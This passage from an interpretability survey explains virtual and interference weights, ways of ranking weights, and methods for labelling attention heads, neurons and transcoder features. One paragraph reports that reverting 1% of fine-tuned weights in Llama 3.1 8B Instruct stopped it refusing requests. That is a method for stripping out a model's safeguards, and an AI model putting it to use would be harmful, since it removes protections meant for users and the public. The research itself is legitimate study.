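Interference weights are still real connections and can affect the output on unusual inputs. One hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool a network. Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore these weights when checking a model's alignment, but say they are not fully convinced.

### Expanding a small language model

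In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on real text. As far as they know, nobody had identified one in such a model by its effect on the training loss. The model has about 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a stream of 256 dimensions. Its single layer has four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons. They trained it on roughly 98 million tokens of English and code.

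The model has no normalisation, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices. A trained transcoder with 4,096 features stands in for the MLP layer. Multiplying out every path between tokens, positions, features and next-token scores gives six families of virtual weights. In the table, "inputs" means the 4,096 tokens plus the 1,024 positions a token can occupy.

| Family | What each weight connects | Number of weights |
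|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | An input to a next-token score | 21.0 million |
| Tokens→Features | An input to a transcoder feature | 21.0 million |
| Features→Logits | A transcoder feature to a next-token score | 16.8 million |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | An input that a head attends to, to a next-token score | 83.9 million |
| Tokens→OV→Features | An input that a head attends to, to a transcoder feature | 83.9 million |
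| QK | A pair of inputs, to the attention between them | 104.9 million |

The expanded version has 331,350,016 weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. It gives exactly the same predictions as the original once the transcoder's errors are added back in. It is far too large to read in full, so Turner and colleagues needed a way to rank the weights.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

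Their first measure, effectiveness, is the size of a weight's effect on the model's predictions. Let *a* be the list of amounts that the weight adds to each next-token score, and *p* the model's probability for each token. Then

effectiveness(*w*) = ½ E<sub>x</sub>[Var<sub>p</sub>(*a*)],

where E<sub>x</sub> is the average over the text and Var<sub>p</sub> is the variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. A weight that raised every score equally would have zero variance, and it would not change the predictions either. The formula comes from a quantity in statistics called Fisher information. It estimates how far the predictions would move if the weight were removed, in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is the natural one.

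For a weight *w* that connects a source with activation *s* directly to the score of token *j*, the formula simplifies to

½ *w*² E<sub>x</sub>[*s*² *p*<sub>j</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>j</sub>)].

The weight has a large effect only if its source is active when token *j* is a plausible but uncertain next token. Suppose *sw* = 1. If the model gives token *j* a probability of 0.3, the expression equals 0.105. With the same weight and a probability of 0.0001, it equals 0.00005, about 2,000 times smaller.

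Effectiveness doesn't show whether the predictions got better or worse. For that, Turner and colleagues defined helpfulness as the average rise in the loss when the weight is ablated. A helpful weight has a positive value and a harmful one a negative value. When the weight leads directly to the score of token *j*, removing it changes the loss at one position in the text by

log(1 − *p*<sub>j</sub>(1 − e<sup>−sw</sup>)) + *sw* (the last term only if *j* is the token that actually comes next).

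With *sw* = 1 and *p*<sub>j</sub> = 0.3, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.79 when *j* comes next and lowers it by 0.21 when another token does, so the weight helps on average only if *j* comes next more than 21% of the time. If *j* never comes next, only the logarithm is left, which is negative for any positive weight. Such a weight therefore does harm whenever it has any effect.

Both measures need data as well as weights, so neither measures form alone. Their advantage over the size of a virtual weight is that they stay the same if we rescale a transcoder feature. But we can't perform these ablations on the original model, because each virtual weight combines many parameters that also contribute to other virtual weights.

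### The ending of ACETYLCHOLINE

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter, by predicting "E" after the token "IN". It predicts "E" because all three of its main paths give that token a fairly high score, even though each path scores some other token highest. The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION".

Among the direct connections from the token "IN", the largest weight leads to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training set, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN", because the other paths lower the score of "utions" enough to make it implausible. The weight is large because the stream is narrow, not because of anything in the training text. The example involves only tokens, so it doesn't depend on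 the quality of the transcoder.

When Turner and colleagues sorted the same weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top tokens were also plausible endings in capital letters. Size is a poor guide here partly because effectiveness varies much more than size does. A typical weight from "IN" is about a third as large as the largest one, but its effectiveness is only about 1/10,000 of the maximum.

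For some features, though, the largest weights are the useful ones. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights connect it to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, while its most negative weights suppress tokens such as " European" and " fran". Sorting these weights by effectiveness barely changes the list.

Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights lead to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves those weights down the list, though it leaves some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

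Small and negative weights can matter as well. One feature is strongly active only on the newline token, mostly in blocks of code. Its weight from that token is small. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but a second set of position weights, which acts through attention, almost exactly cancels them. The attention heads activate the feature by signaling that the text is code. Other whitespace tokens receive a similar signal, but large negative weights from those tokens keep the feature mostly off. Effectiveness and helpfulness both ranked these negative weights near the top, along with the small newline weight.

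### How many weights matter?

Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the whole expanded model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text not used in training. For comparison, the full model's loss is 3.38 nats, and guessing uniformly among all tokens would give 8.32.

| Share of weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

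Removing 85% of the weights therefore reduces the model's improvement over guessing by only about 1.4%. Removing the smallest weights instead gave much worse results at every level. With only 1% of the weights left, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, the loss was much higher.

Researchers measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights over a billion tokens to see how it relates to effectiveness. Ineffective weights had almost no effect on the loss, as expected. Moderately effective weights were a mixture of helpful and harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in every family the most helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. A very effective weight is therefore very likely to be helpful, but a moderately effective one could be helpful or harmful.

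There are still far too many helpful weights for anyone to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Some of these values could be due to chance, but even after excluding the uncertain ones, Turner and colleagues estimate that this one-layer model has tens of millions of helpful weights.

Most of those weights help very little. In the sample, 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. In the full model, 2.43% would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original parameter count. This estimate is rough because it rests on fewer than 200 sampled weights and assumes that removing many weights together has the same effect as removing them one at a time.

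The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so some of the harmful weights might have shrunk with more training. They probably wouldn't all have disappeared, since the toy networks kept their interference weights after much longer training.

### The cost of measuring larger models

Effectiveness takes relatively little compute to calculate for weights that lead directly to a score. The average in the simplified formula doesn't contain *w*, so one pass over the text is enough for every such weight. Turner and colleagues used about 537 million tokens to calculate effectiveness for all six families.

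Helpfulness usually takes much more work to measure, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, and it takes a lot of text to tell which effect is larger. Outside the families that lead directly to a score, measuring it also requires ablating each weight separately. That is why Turner and colleagues measured helpfulness only for samples of weights, even in a model this small.

The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features, so ten million features would have about 100 trillion. Olah and colleagues say they already train transcoders with tens of millions of features and may eventually need billions. They therefore used their toy model to test substitutes that take less computation, such as how often a connection is active and its average effect on the target unit. These substitutes missed many real weights, but they looked more promising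 when judged by how much of the weights' total benefit they captured.

Researchers have used substitutes of this kind to find hints of interference in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Turner and colleagues report that many of its virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because the two features they connect were never active together. This is weaker evidence than a measured effect on the loss, since the features might still occur together in rarer text. A strong negative weight might also be keeping the second feature off.

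Another option is to learn which weights matter instead of testing them one by one. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give every part of a network an adjustable score, keep a random number of the highest-scoring parts at each step, and use gradient descent to improve the ranking. They applied this to the changes fine-tuning had made to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Returning 1% of the weights to their earlier values stopped the model refusing requests without damaging its other abilities. These were ordinary weights, which are far less numerous than virtual ones, so this result doesn't show that the method could sort all the connections in a model of that size.

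Turner and colleagues doubt that a better ranking would make their small model readable. Pruning by effectiveness already leaves about as many weights as they estimate to be helpful, so a more accurate measure would remove few more. They think the problem is the basis, the set of units between which they measured connections. Suppose a model has learned that tokens that end a word are usually followed by tokens that begin one. If there are 1,000 tokens of each kind, stating this rule token by token takes a million weights, all of them helpful, whereas a basis with one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word" needs only one weight to state it.

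## Which kinds of component can be recognised from the weights alone?

Researchers can use the weights alone to identify attention heads that copy tokens, attention heads that apply a simple relation such as country to capital, and neurons tied to a small group of words. A single large weight may be interference, so researchers look for a pattern across a whole matrix or weight vector. Most of these measurements don't require text, but checking the labels usually does.

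### Copying heads

A copying head raises the probability of whatever token it attends to. To look for one, multiply the head's OV matrix out to the vocabulary:

*M* = *W*<sub>U</sub>*W*<sub>O</sub>*W*<sub>V</sub>*W*<sub>E</sub>.

Here *W*<sub>E</sub> holds the token embeddings, and *W*<sub>U</sub> is the final matrix that turns the residual stream into next-token scores. An eigenvector of *M* is a weighted mix of tokens that *M* turns into a multiple of the same mix. The multiple is its eigenvalue, λ. If λ is positive, attending to those tokens raises the scores of the same tokens. Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues to detect copying, and the usual summary is

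copying score = Σλ / Σ|λ|.

The score is 1 if every eigenvalue is positive and −1 if every one is negative. A random matrix scores about 0, because its positive and negative eigenvalues balance. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]], in which each token mostly raises its own logit, has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and scores 1. The matrix [[0, 1], [1, 0]], in which each token raises only the other's logit, has eigenvalues 1 and −1 and scores 0.

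For GPT-2 Small, *M* has about 50,000 rows and columns, but at most 64 of its eigenvalues are nonzero, since everything passes through the head's 64 dimensions. The 64 × 64 matrix *W*<sub>V</sub>*W*<sub>E</sub>*W*<sub>U</sub>*W*<sub>O</sub> has the same nonzero eigenvalues, so the score takes little compute. The score also passes the invariance test, because changing the axes inside the head or rotating the stream leaves *M* unchanged, and the ratio removes any overall scale.

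In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had strongly positive eigenvalues, which matched what Elhage and colleagues saw when they read the largest entries of the matrices. An induction head has to match identical tokens on the QK side and copy on the OV side, and all the induction heads in a two-layer model scored near the maximum on both. In a behavioural test, these heads also found and continued repeats in sequences of random tokens, where ordinary knowledge of language doesn't help.

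A high score doesn't prove that a head copies every token. The matrix [[−1, −4], [2, 5]] has eigenvalues 1 and 3, so it gets the maximum score of 1, but its first token lowers its own logit. In slightly larger models, some heads copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words rather than the words themselves. Elhage and colleagues tried other definitions, such as how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, and found none of them fully satisfactory.

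### Heads that apply a relation between words

*M* can contain patterns other than copying. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, searched for 20 relations between words, including copying, country to capital, adjective to comparative, and English to French. For each relation, they made a list of word pairs, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo) for country to capital. The relation score is the share of pairs for which the second word is among the *k* tokens that the head promotes most when it attends to the first. They usually set *k* to 10, or to 25 for the Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary.

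A head counted as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%, a threshold chosen partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads. A head that handles only one country in six therefore gets the label, but that is still far above chance, since ten tokens drawn at random from 50,000 would include the right capital only 0.02% of the time. The score depends on the order of the entries in each row of *M*, so it passes the invariance test.

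Elhelo and Geva applied their method, MAPS, to six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1 70B. They first checked the scores by running prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recording which tokens each head promoted. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation with the scores from the weights was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations. For a word's last letter, it was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word, and 0.36 when it could also attend to the rest of the prompt. The check and the score both use the same vocabulary matrix to interpret the head's output. The check shows that the head processes real text much as it processes bare embeddings, but not that the model uses the result.

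Ablation does test that. When Elhelo and Geva removed from Pythia 12B up to 150 of the heads that scored highest for mapping countries to their capitals, the model's accuracy on questions about capitals fell from 97% to zero. Removing random heads left it at 95%, and accuracy on unrelated tasks hardly moved. The heads for comparatives were less specialised. Without them, accuracy on comparatives fell from 91% to 20%, but accuracy on other tasks also dropped, from 92% to 63%. The effects were often smaller in the Llama models. Since the experiment removed many heads together, it supports the labels as a group but doesn't confirm each one.

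In GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, MAPS recovered every head that earlier studies had identified as copying names or supplying capitals. It also found 25 more heads with similar scores in Small and 46 more in Medium. The additional heads may be false positives, or they may perform these functions in sentences that the earlier studies didn't test.

A list of relations will miss any function not on it, so Elhelo and Geva also looked for patterns without using a list. For each head in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, they took the 30 tokens whose embeddings the OV matrix lengthened most, listed the five tokens each promoted, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. It found one in 62% of the heads. One pattern led from day to month, month to year and year to decade. In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern.

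All of this concerns what a head writes once it attends to a token. MAPS leaves out the QK matrix, so a head labelled "country to capital" might seldom attend to countries.

### Heads that work together

An induction head depends on an earlier head that copies information about each token to the position after it. The induction head can then search for positions that follow an earlier copy of the current token. To find such partnerships in the weights, Elhage and colleagues defined a composition score. For an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, it is

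‖*W*<sub>QK</sub><sup>(2)</sup>*W*<sub>OV</sub><sup>(1)</sup>‖ / (‖*W*<sub>QK</sub><sup>(2)</sup>‖ ‖*W*<sub>OV</sub><sup>(1)</sup>‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high when head 1 writes strongly in the directions that head 2 uses for its keys. Transposing the QK matrix gives the score for queries, and replacing it with head 2's OV matrix gives the score for values. (The structural connectivity that Li, Han and colleagues compared with activity is a product of the same kind.)

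In the two-layer model, the score linked the induction heads to a head that attends to the previous token. The published diagram was wrong because the code had moved a matrix from one end of the product to the other, which changes the product's size but not its eigenvalues. The corrected scores showed that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that a few strong directions can dominate the composition score. They propose a measure that ignores strength altogether. Each head in GPT-2 Small reads from and writes to 64-dimensional subspaces of the 768-dimensional stream. Let the columns of *U* be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace one head writes to, and let *U*′ do the same for a subspace that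 a later head reads from. The projection kernel is

PK = ‖*U*<sup>T</sup>*U*′‖² = Σ cos² θ<sub>i</sub>,

where the θ<sub>i</sub> are the angles between the two subspaces. It is 64 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random subspaces would score about 64²/768 = 5.3.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose, for example, that an earlier head writes in two directions with strengths 10 and 1, and a later head also reads in two directions with strengths 10 and 1.

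- If they share only the strong direction, the composition score is 100/101 = 0.99 and the projection kernel is 1 out of 2.
- If they share both directions, but each head's strong direction is the other's weak one, the composition score is √200/101 = 0.14 and the projection kernel is 2 out of 2.

Neither answer is wrong, because the composition score is closer to measuring how much one head could influence another, while the projection kernel measures how much of the residual stream the two heads share.

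Both measures pass the invariance test once the normalisation gains have been multiplied into the neighbouring matrices. The projection kernel passes even though it uses *W*<sub>Q</sub> on its own, because changing the axes inside a head alters the entries of *W*<sub>Q</sub> but not the subspace its rows span. For the same reason, rotary position encoding doesn't affect it. Yamagiwa and colleagues also tried a simplified composition score that multiplies *W*<sub>Q</sub> directly by *W*<sub>O</sub>, but it fails the test because its value depends on the choice of axes.

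To compare the measures, the researchers used the 36 heads in GPT-2 Small, out of 144, that already had labels. Most of the labels came from Wang and colleagues' 2023 study of sentences about John and Mary, and the rest came from the heads' attention behaviour. The researchers ranked pairs of heads by each measure and checked whether labelled heads came near the top. In the table, a perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one would score roughly the share of labelled heads, which is 0.25 in GPT-2 Small.

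| Model | Projection kernel | Composition score | Simplified composition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.395 | 0.265 | 0.303 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.268 | 0.141 | 0.224 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.251 | 0.190 | 0.222 |

The projection kernel did best in all three models but was far from perfect. The ordinary composition score was barely better than chance in GPT-2 Small, and the simplified score beat it in all three models despite failing the invariance test. Passing the test evidently doesn't make a measurement informative, and training may leave useful information in the numbers that a measurement must ignore to pass.

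Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested whether heads with the same label use similar subspaces. In GPT-2 Small, a pair of heads with the same label outranked another pair about 81% of the time. But such pairs are rare (only 15 of the 10,296 pairs consist of two induction heads), so most of the top-ranked pairs still had different labels or none. Some connections that Wang and colleagues found by intervention also had low scores. The labels come mainly from one task, so a measure could do badly here and still detect connections that matter elsewhere.

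The method led to one discovery. Head 7 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small reads from directions that many earlier heads write to, and writes to directions that many later heads read. Yamagiwa and colleagues guessed that it attends to its own position and passes information along, and its attention patterns confirmed the first part of this guess. It is less clear whether later heads need this head, because the residual stream carries the same information forward without it.

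### Neurons that strengthen or weaken a signal

A neuron reads one direction in the stream and writes another, and the angle between the two is a simple measure of form. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, applied it to 12 recent models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Their neurons are gated, so each one reads two directions. If *x* is the normalised stream, the neuron adds

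Swish(*w*<sub>gate</sub>·*x*) × (*w*<sub>in</sub>·*x*) × *w*<sub>out</sub>

to the stream. Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. (The Gemma models use GELU in its place.)

The main measurement is the cosine between *w*<sub>in</sub> and *w*<sub>out</sub>. If it is near 1, an active neuron adds more of the signal it read, which Gerstner and Schütze call enrichment. If it is near −1, the neuron removes some of that signal, which they call depletion. If it is near 0, the neuron writes something different from what it read. The cosine between *w*<sub>gate</sub> and *w*<sub>out</sub> then splits each group in two. The cutoff for both cosines is 0.5.

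| Cosine of *w*<sub>in</sub> and *w*<sub>out</sub> | Gate aligned with output | Gate not aligned with output |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| In between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

A conditional enrichment neuron might strengthen the prediction "review" only when the stream also indicates that a verb should come next. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction, and the size and sign of what it writes depend on the other input. An orthogonal output neuron writes something unrelated to either input.

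Flipping the signs of both *w*<sub>in</sub> and *w*<sub>out</sub> leaves a gated neuron's function unchanged but reverses the sign of the cosine between *w*<sub>gate</sub> and *w*<sub>out</sub>. That sign carries no information, so Gerstner and Schütze use only the cosine's size. Rescaling a neuron or rotating the stream doesn't change the classes, but multiplying the normalisation gains into the reading weights could change them, because it changes the directions that the neuron reads.

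In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons fell outside the orthogonal output class, and in layers 7 to 11 up to half did. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, conditional enrichment was most common in the early-middle layers, and the last few layers tended towards depletion. GPT-2, which has no gates, showed nearly the opposite pattern, with its depletion neurons mostly in earlier layers. The pattern therefore seems to depend on the architecture.

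The boundaries between the classes are somewhat arbitrary. In a space with about 3,000 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even 0.3 would be a strong relation. Yet the scheme groups a neuron with that cosine with neurons that show no relation. When Gerstner and Schütze plotted every neuron, they found no cluster around zero, and many of the neurons they had called orthogonal were weaker versions of the enrichment type.

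They haven't yet tested the labels by ablation. Their evidence for what the classes do comes from case studies of individual neurons, mostly in the last layers of OLMo-7B, and they acknowledge that they picked neurons they expected to be interpretable. Even so, one neuron in the depletion class didn't fit its label neatly. It usually removes the direction for "again", but when "again" is already a plausible next word, the gate's input is slightly negative, Swish gives a small negative number, and the neuron strengthens "again" instead. Predicting this from the weights is possible, but it requires working through the formula rather than relying on the cosine.

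### Splitting a neuron into several meanings

A cosine can show that a neuron strengthens a signal, but not what the signal is. To find out, one can multiply the neuron's output weights by the vocabulary matrix and read off the tokens it promotes most, though these may be a jumble if the neuron is polysemantic. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces a method called ROTATE to separate the meanings of such a neuron.

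They start from a statistic called kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme and the rest are close to average:

Kurt(*z*) = E[((*z* − μ)/σ)⁴] − 3,

where *z* is the list of token scores, μ their mean and σ their standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. If a neuron raised 10 tokens out of 10,000 by the same amount and left the others alone, the kurtosis would be about 995. In two models where earlier researchers had identified neurons for single concepts, the median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% and 95% of random neurons from the same layers.

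ROTATE looks for directions with high kurtosis that stay close to the neuron's weight vector *w*. It rotates *w* into a new vector *v* and adjusts the rotation to minimise

−λ log(1 + Kurt(*z*)) + 1 − cos(*v*, *w*),

where *z* now holds the token scores of *v*, and λ sets how much kurtosis counts against closeness. After finding one direction, the method hides the tokens responsible for it and searches again, up to 50 times per weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the results vocabulary channels. Rescaling the neuron or rotating the stream changes neither the kurtosis nor the cosine, so the method passes the invariance test. The search begins from a random point, but four runs on the same 50 neurons recovered nearly the same channels, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matching ones.

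The search uses no text, but the labelling does. A language model described each channel from its top tokens and from texts that activated it. To test each description, a language model was given a separate prompt and wrote new texts, some that fitted the description and some that didn't. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 71% of the descriptions passed, meaning that the neuron was significantly more active on the texts that fitted. The figure was 58% in layer 22, and 46–47% in the two layers tested in Gemma-2-2B. For features from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to split activations into a few active features at a time), 33–49% of descriptions passed, compared with 17–25% of random descriptions.

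Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from a neuron's reading weights. The neuron's activation fell towards zero on the texts assigned to that channel and barely changed on others. The large drop was partly guaranteed, because they had assigned each text to the channel that its stream vector matched best. The output-side test is less open to this objection. They fed a neuron's output weights into the model as if they were a token's vector and had the model put them into words. Removing a channel cut the frequency of its own tokens by 87–90%, while removing a different channel raised their frequency by 14–24%.

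The channels were most useful for explaining moderate activity. For texts ranked between 100th and 500th by how strongly they activate a neuron, a language model judge preferred descriptions built from the channels to those from a leading activation-based method in 63–69% of comparisons. Activation-based methods usually use only the strongest examples, so they can miss a neuron's less prominent meanings.

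### Features of a transcoder

The connections between a transcoder's features also have a part that needs no data. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed, an earlier feature's direct effect on a later one is its activation times the virtual weight between them, which is the same for every text. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, used these virtual weights to describe features automatically, with a method called WeightLens. It works through the layers in order:

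1. Multiply the direction that the feature reads by the token embeddings, and keep any token whose score is an extreme outlier (at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, depending on the model).
2. Find earlier features whose virtual weight to this one is more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, and add the tokens that describe them.
3. Run the model on each candidate token, and keep only those that activate the feature.

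The last step matters because an interference weight can be an outlier too. This step also means that WeightLens isn't purely a measurement of form, though it needs far less computation than searching a large collection of text. The method can also list the tokens that a feature promotes, but it doesn't check them in this way.

This procedure produced a confirmed description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma, language-model judges rated the descriptions as good as or better than activation-based ones at predicting texts that would activate the feature. The descriptions did worse on purity, which measures whether the feature stays inactive on other texts. Many features evidently respond to context as well as to the listed tokens. For features where WeightLens found no description, the activation-based descriptions were also poor.

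WeightLens only partly passes the invariance test. If we double a feature's reading weights and halve its writing weights, the transcoder computes the same function, but the feature's virtual weights to later features halve and may no longer count as outliers. Fixing the length of every writing vector beforehand would solve this. A more basic problem is that the transcoder is itself trained on activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, repeats a warning from Olah that a transcoder can predict a layer's output accurately without using the same mechanism. In that case, we could read the transcoder's weights correctly and still misdescribe how the model works.

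Two features can also look alike and have different effects. A research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and both promote green-related tokens. When researchers suppressed one, the model said that grass was red. Suppressing the other didn't affect the answer about grass, but it changed the hex code the model gave for green from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. The effects differed because the first feature connected to later features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the second connected mainly to features for writing colour codes.

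To test the idea more widely, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features from most to least likely to be that one. In the table, a score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random guessing would give 0.5.

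| What Claude saw about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| The same texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, this would move the right feature from an average position of about 2.8 to about 2.4. The gain is modest and comes from only ten groups, and Anthropic presents the note as preliminary. The connections also don't measure form alone, because the researchers weighted them by how often the features are active together. According to Golimblevskaia and colleagues, such corrected weights often differ substantially from the raw ones and depend on the text used.

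### Why the vocabulary helps

These methods work best near the vocabulary, where one side of a matrix already has a meaning. GPT-4o found a pattern in 60–96% of heads in the middle and upper layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, where heads write in directions close to those of output tokens, but in only 20–60% of heads in the early and last layers. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early heads compute general-purpose features for later layers to use, which no pair of tokens can express. ROTATE's descriptions for Llama passed about half the time in layers 4 and 8, and 71% of the time in layer 18.

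WeightLens starts from the input tokens instead, and it works well in early layers. In Gemma and Llama, the share of features it could describe fell in the middle of the network and partly recovered later. Layer 12 of Gemma was the hardest to read, with most of its features responding to very specific contexts rather than particular tokens. GPT-2 showed no such drop, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues suspect that rotary position encoding explains the difference.

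Composition scores, the projection kernel and the read-write cosines don't use the vocabulary, so researchers can compute them at any depth. But these measures give only the strength or the sign of a relation. For example, the cosine of a depletion neuron in the middle of a network shows that the neuron weakens something, but not what it weakens.

The known side of the matrix can be a set of named variables instead of a vocabulary. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks on logical formulas, with each input standing for a true-or-false variable. To compute "*x*<sub>3</sub> and *x*<sub>6</sub>", a neuron can use ReLU(*x*<sub>3</sub> + *x*<sub>6</sub> − 1), which is positive only if both are true. The trained networks repeated such calculations across several neurons, so two variables joined by "and" had positive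 weights to the same set of neurons. In some of these networks, Adler and colleagues could recover the whole formula from the signs of the weights alone. Rescaling a ReLU neuron never changes those signs. But nearly all of the networks had a single hidden layer, with named variables on one side and the answer on the other.

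## Which kinds of component can be recognised by what they do?

Researchers can run a network to recognise heads that attend to the previous token, induction heads, heads that carry a name to the end of a sentence, and heads that carry information about which task to perform. They assign some of these labels by recording where a head attends, and others by removing the head and measuring how much worse the network performs, which takes much more computation.

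### Labels from attention patterns

The previous-token score is the average share of attention that a head gives to the token just before the current one. A head with a high score is a previous-token head.

To find induction heads, researchers usually give the model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention from each token in the repeat to the token that followed the same token in the first copy.

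Take the sequence K R T K R T, with some made-up attention weights:

| Current position | Earlier occurrence | Where an induction head should look | Attention there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (K) | 1 | 2 (R) | 0.9 |
| 5 (R) | 2 | 3 (T) | 0.8 |
| 6 (T) | 3 | 4 (K) | 0.7 |

The head's score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3 = 0.8. A previous-token head would attend to positions 3, 4 and 5 instead and score close to zero. But a head that spread its attention evenly would score (1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6)/3 = 0.21, so real tests use longer sequences to lower this chance score. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) repeats 50 random tokens and averages over 1,000 such sequences. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) uses 128 tokens, so the chance score is about 0.008.

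An induction head must also copy the token it attends to, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) add a copying score in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The score compares how much a head's output raises the attended token's logit with how much it raises the logits of all the tokens in the sequence. In models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads that attend to the right token but lower its logit.

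These attention scores pass the invariance test, since none of the exact symmetries changes where a head attends. They also have some independent support. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that the copying score correlates well with the eigenvalue score computed from the weights, and that the prefix-matching score correlates well with a similar measure of the QK side. The researchers relied on behaviour in larger models because MLP layers make the weights much harder to analyse.

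Both scores are continuous, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. *What Survives the Reset* uses 0.3 for induction heads and 0.5 for previous-token heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B (about 30) reach 0.3 and that some score as high as 0.98. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) sets thresholds for both prefix matching and copying, and only 7 of the 1,024 heads in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pass. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of heads in each model, which would be about 20 in a model of this size. Using a fixed percentage makes models easy to compare, but it labels some heads as induction heads even in a model that has none.

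A high score doesn't show how much a model depends on a head. In the eight small models that *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examines, the top induction head scored between 0.87 and 0.98. Removing that head clearly damaged copying in three of the models, but the effect was weak or statistically insignificant in the GPT-2 family. Removing every induction head can do far more damage. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this reduced predictions on artificial sequences to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

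### Three ways to remove a head

A transformer expects some output from every head, so removing one means putting something else in its place.

- Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of reference texts.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another text, picked at random.

Suppose a head writes 12 in some direction when a statement is true and 10 when it is false. Later layers may treat 11 as a constant background and use only the difference from it. On a true statement, mean ablation replaces the 12 with 11, which removes the signal and keeps the background. Resampling replaces it with 12 or 10, so it either changes nothing or reverses the signal. Zero ablation removes the background too, and later layers may respond to the 0 as if the statement were extremely false.

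Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale:

λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ.

Here *v* is the replacement value, *m* the midpoint between the component's values on a true statement and its false counterpart, and Δ the counterpart's value minus the normal one. An untouched component has λ = 1. At λ = 0 the signal is gone, and at λ = −1 it is reversed. In the example, Δ is −2 on a true statement, and mean ablation gives λ = 0. Zero ablation gives values that the researcher didn't choose, λ = −11 on a true statement and λ = +11 on a false one, where the normal signal becomes eleven times stronger.

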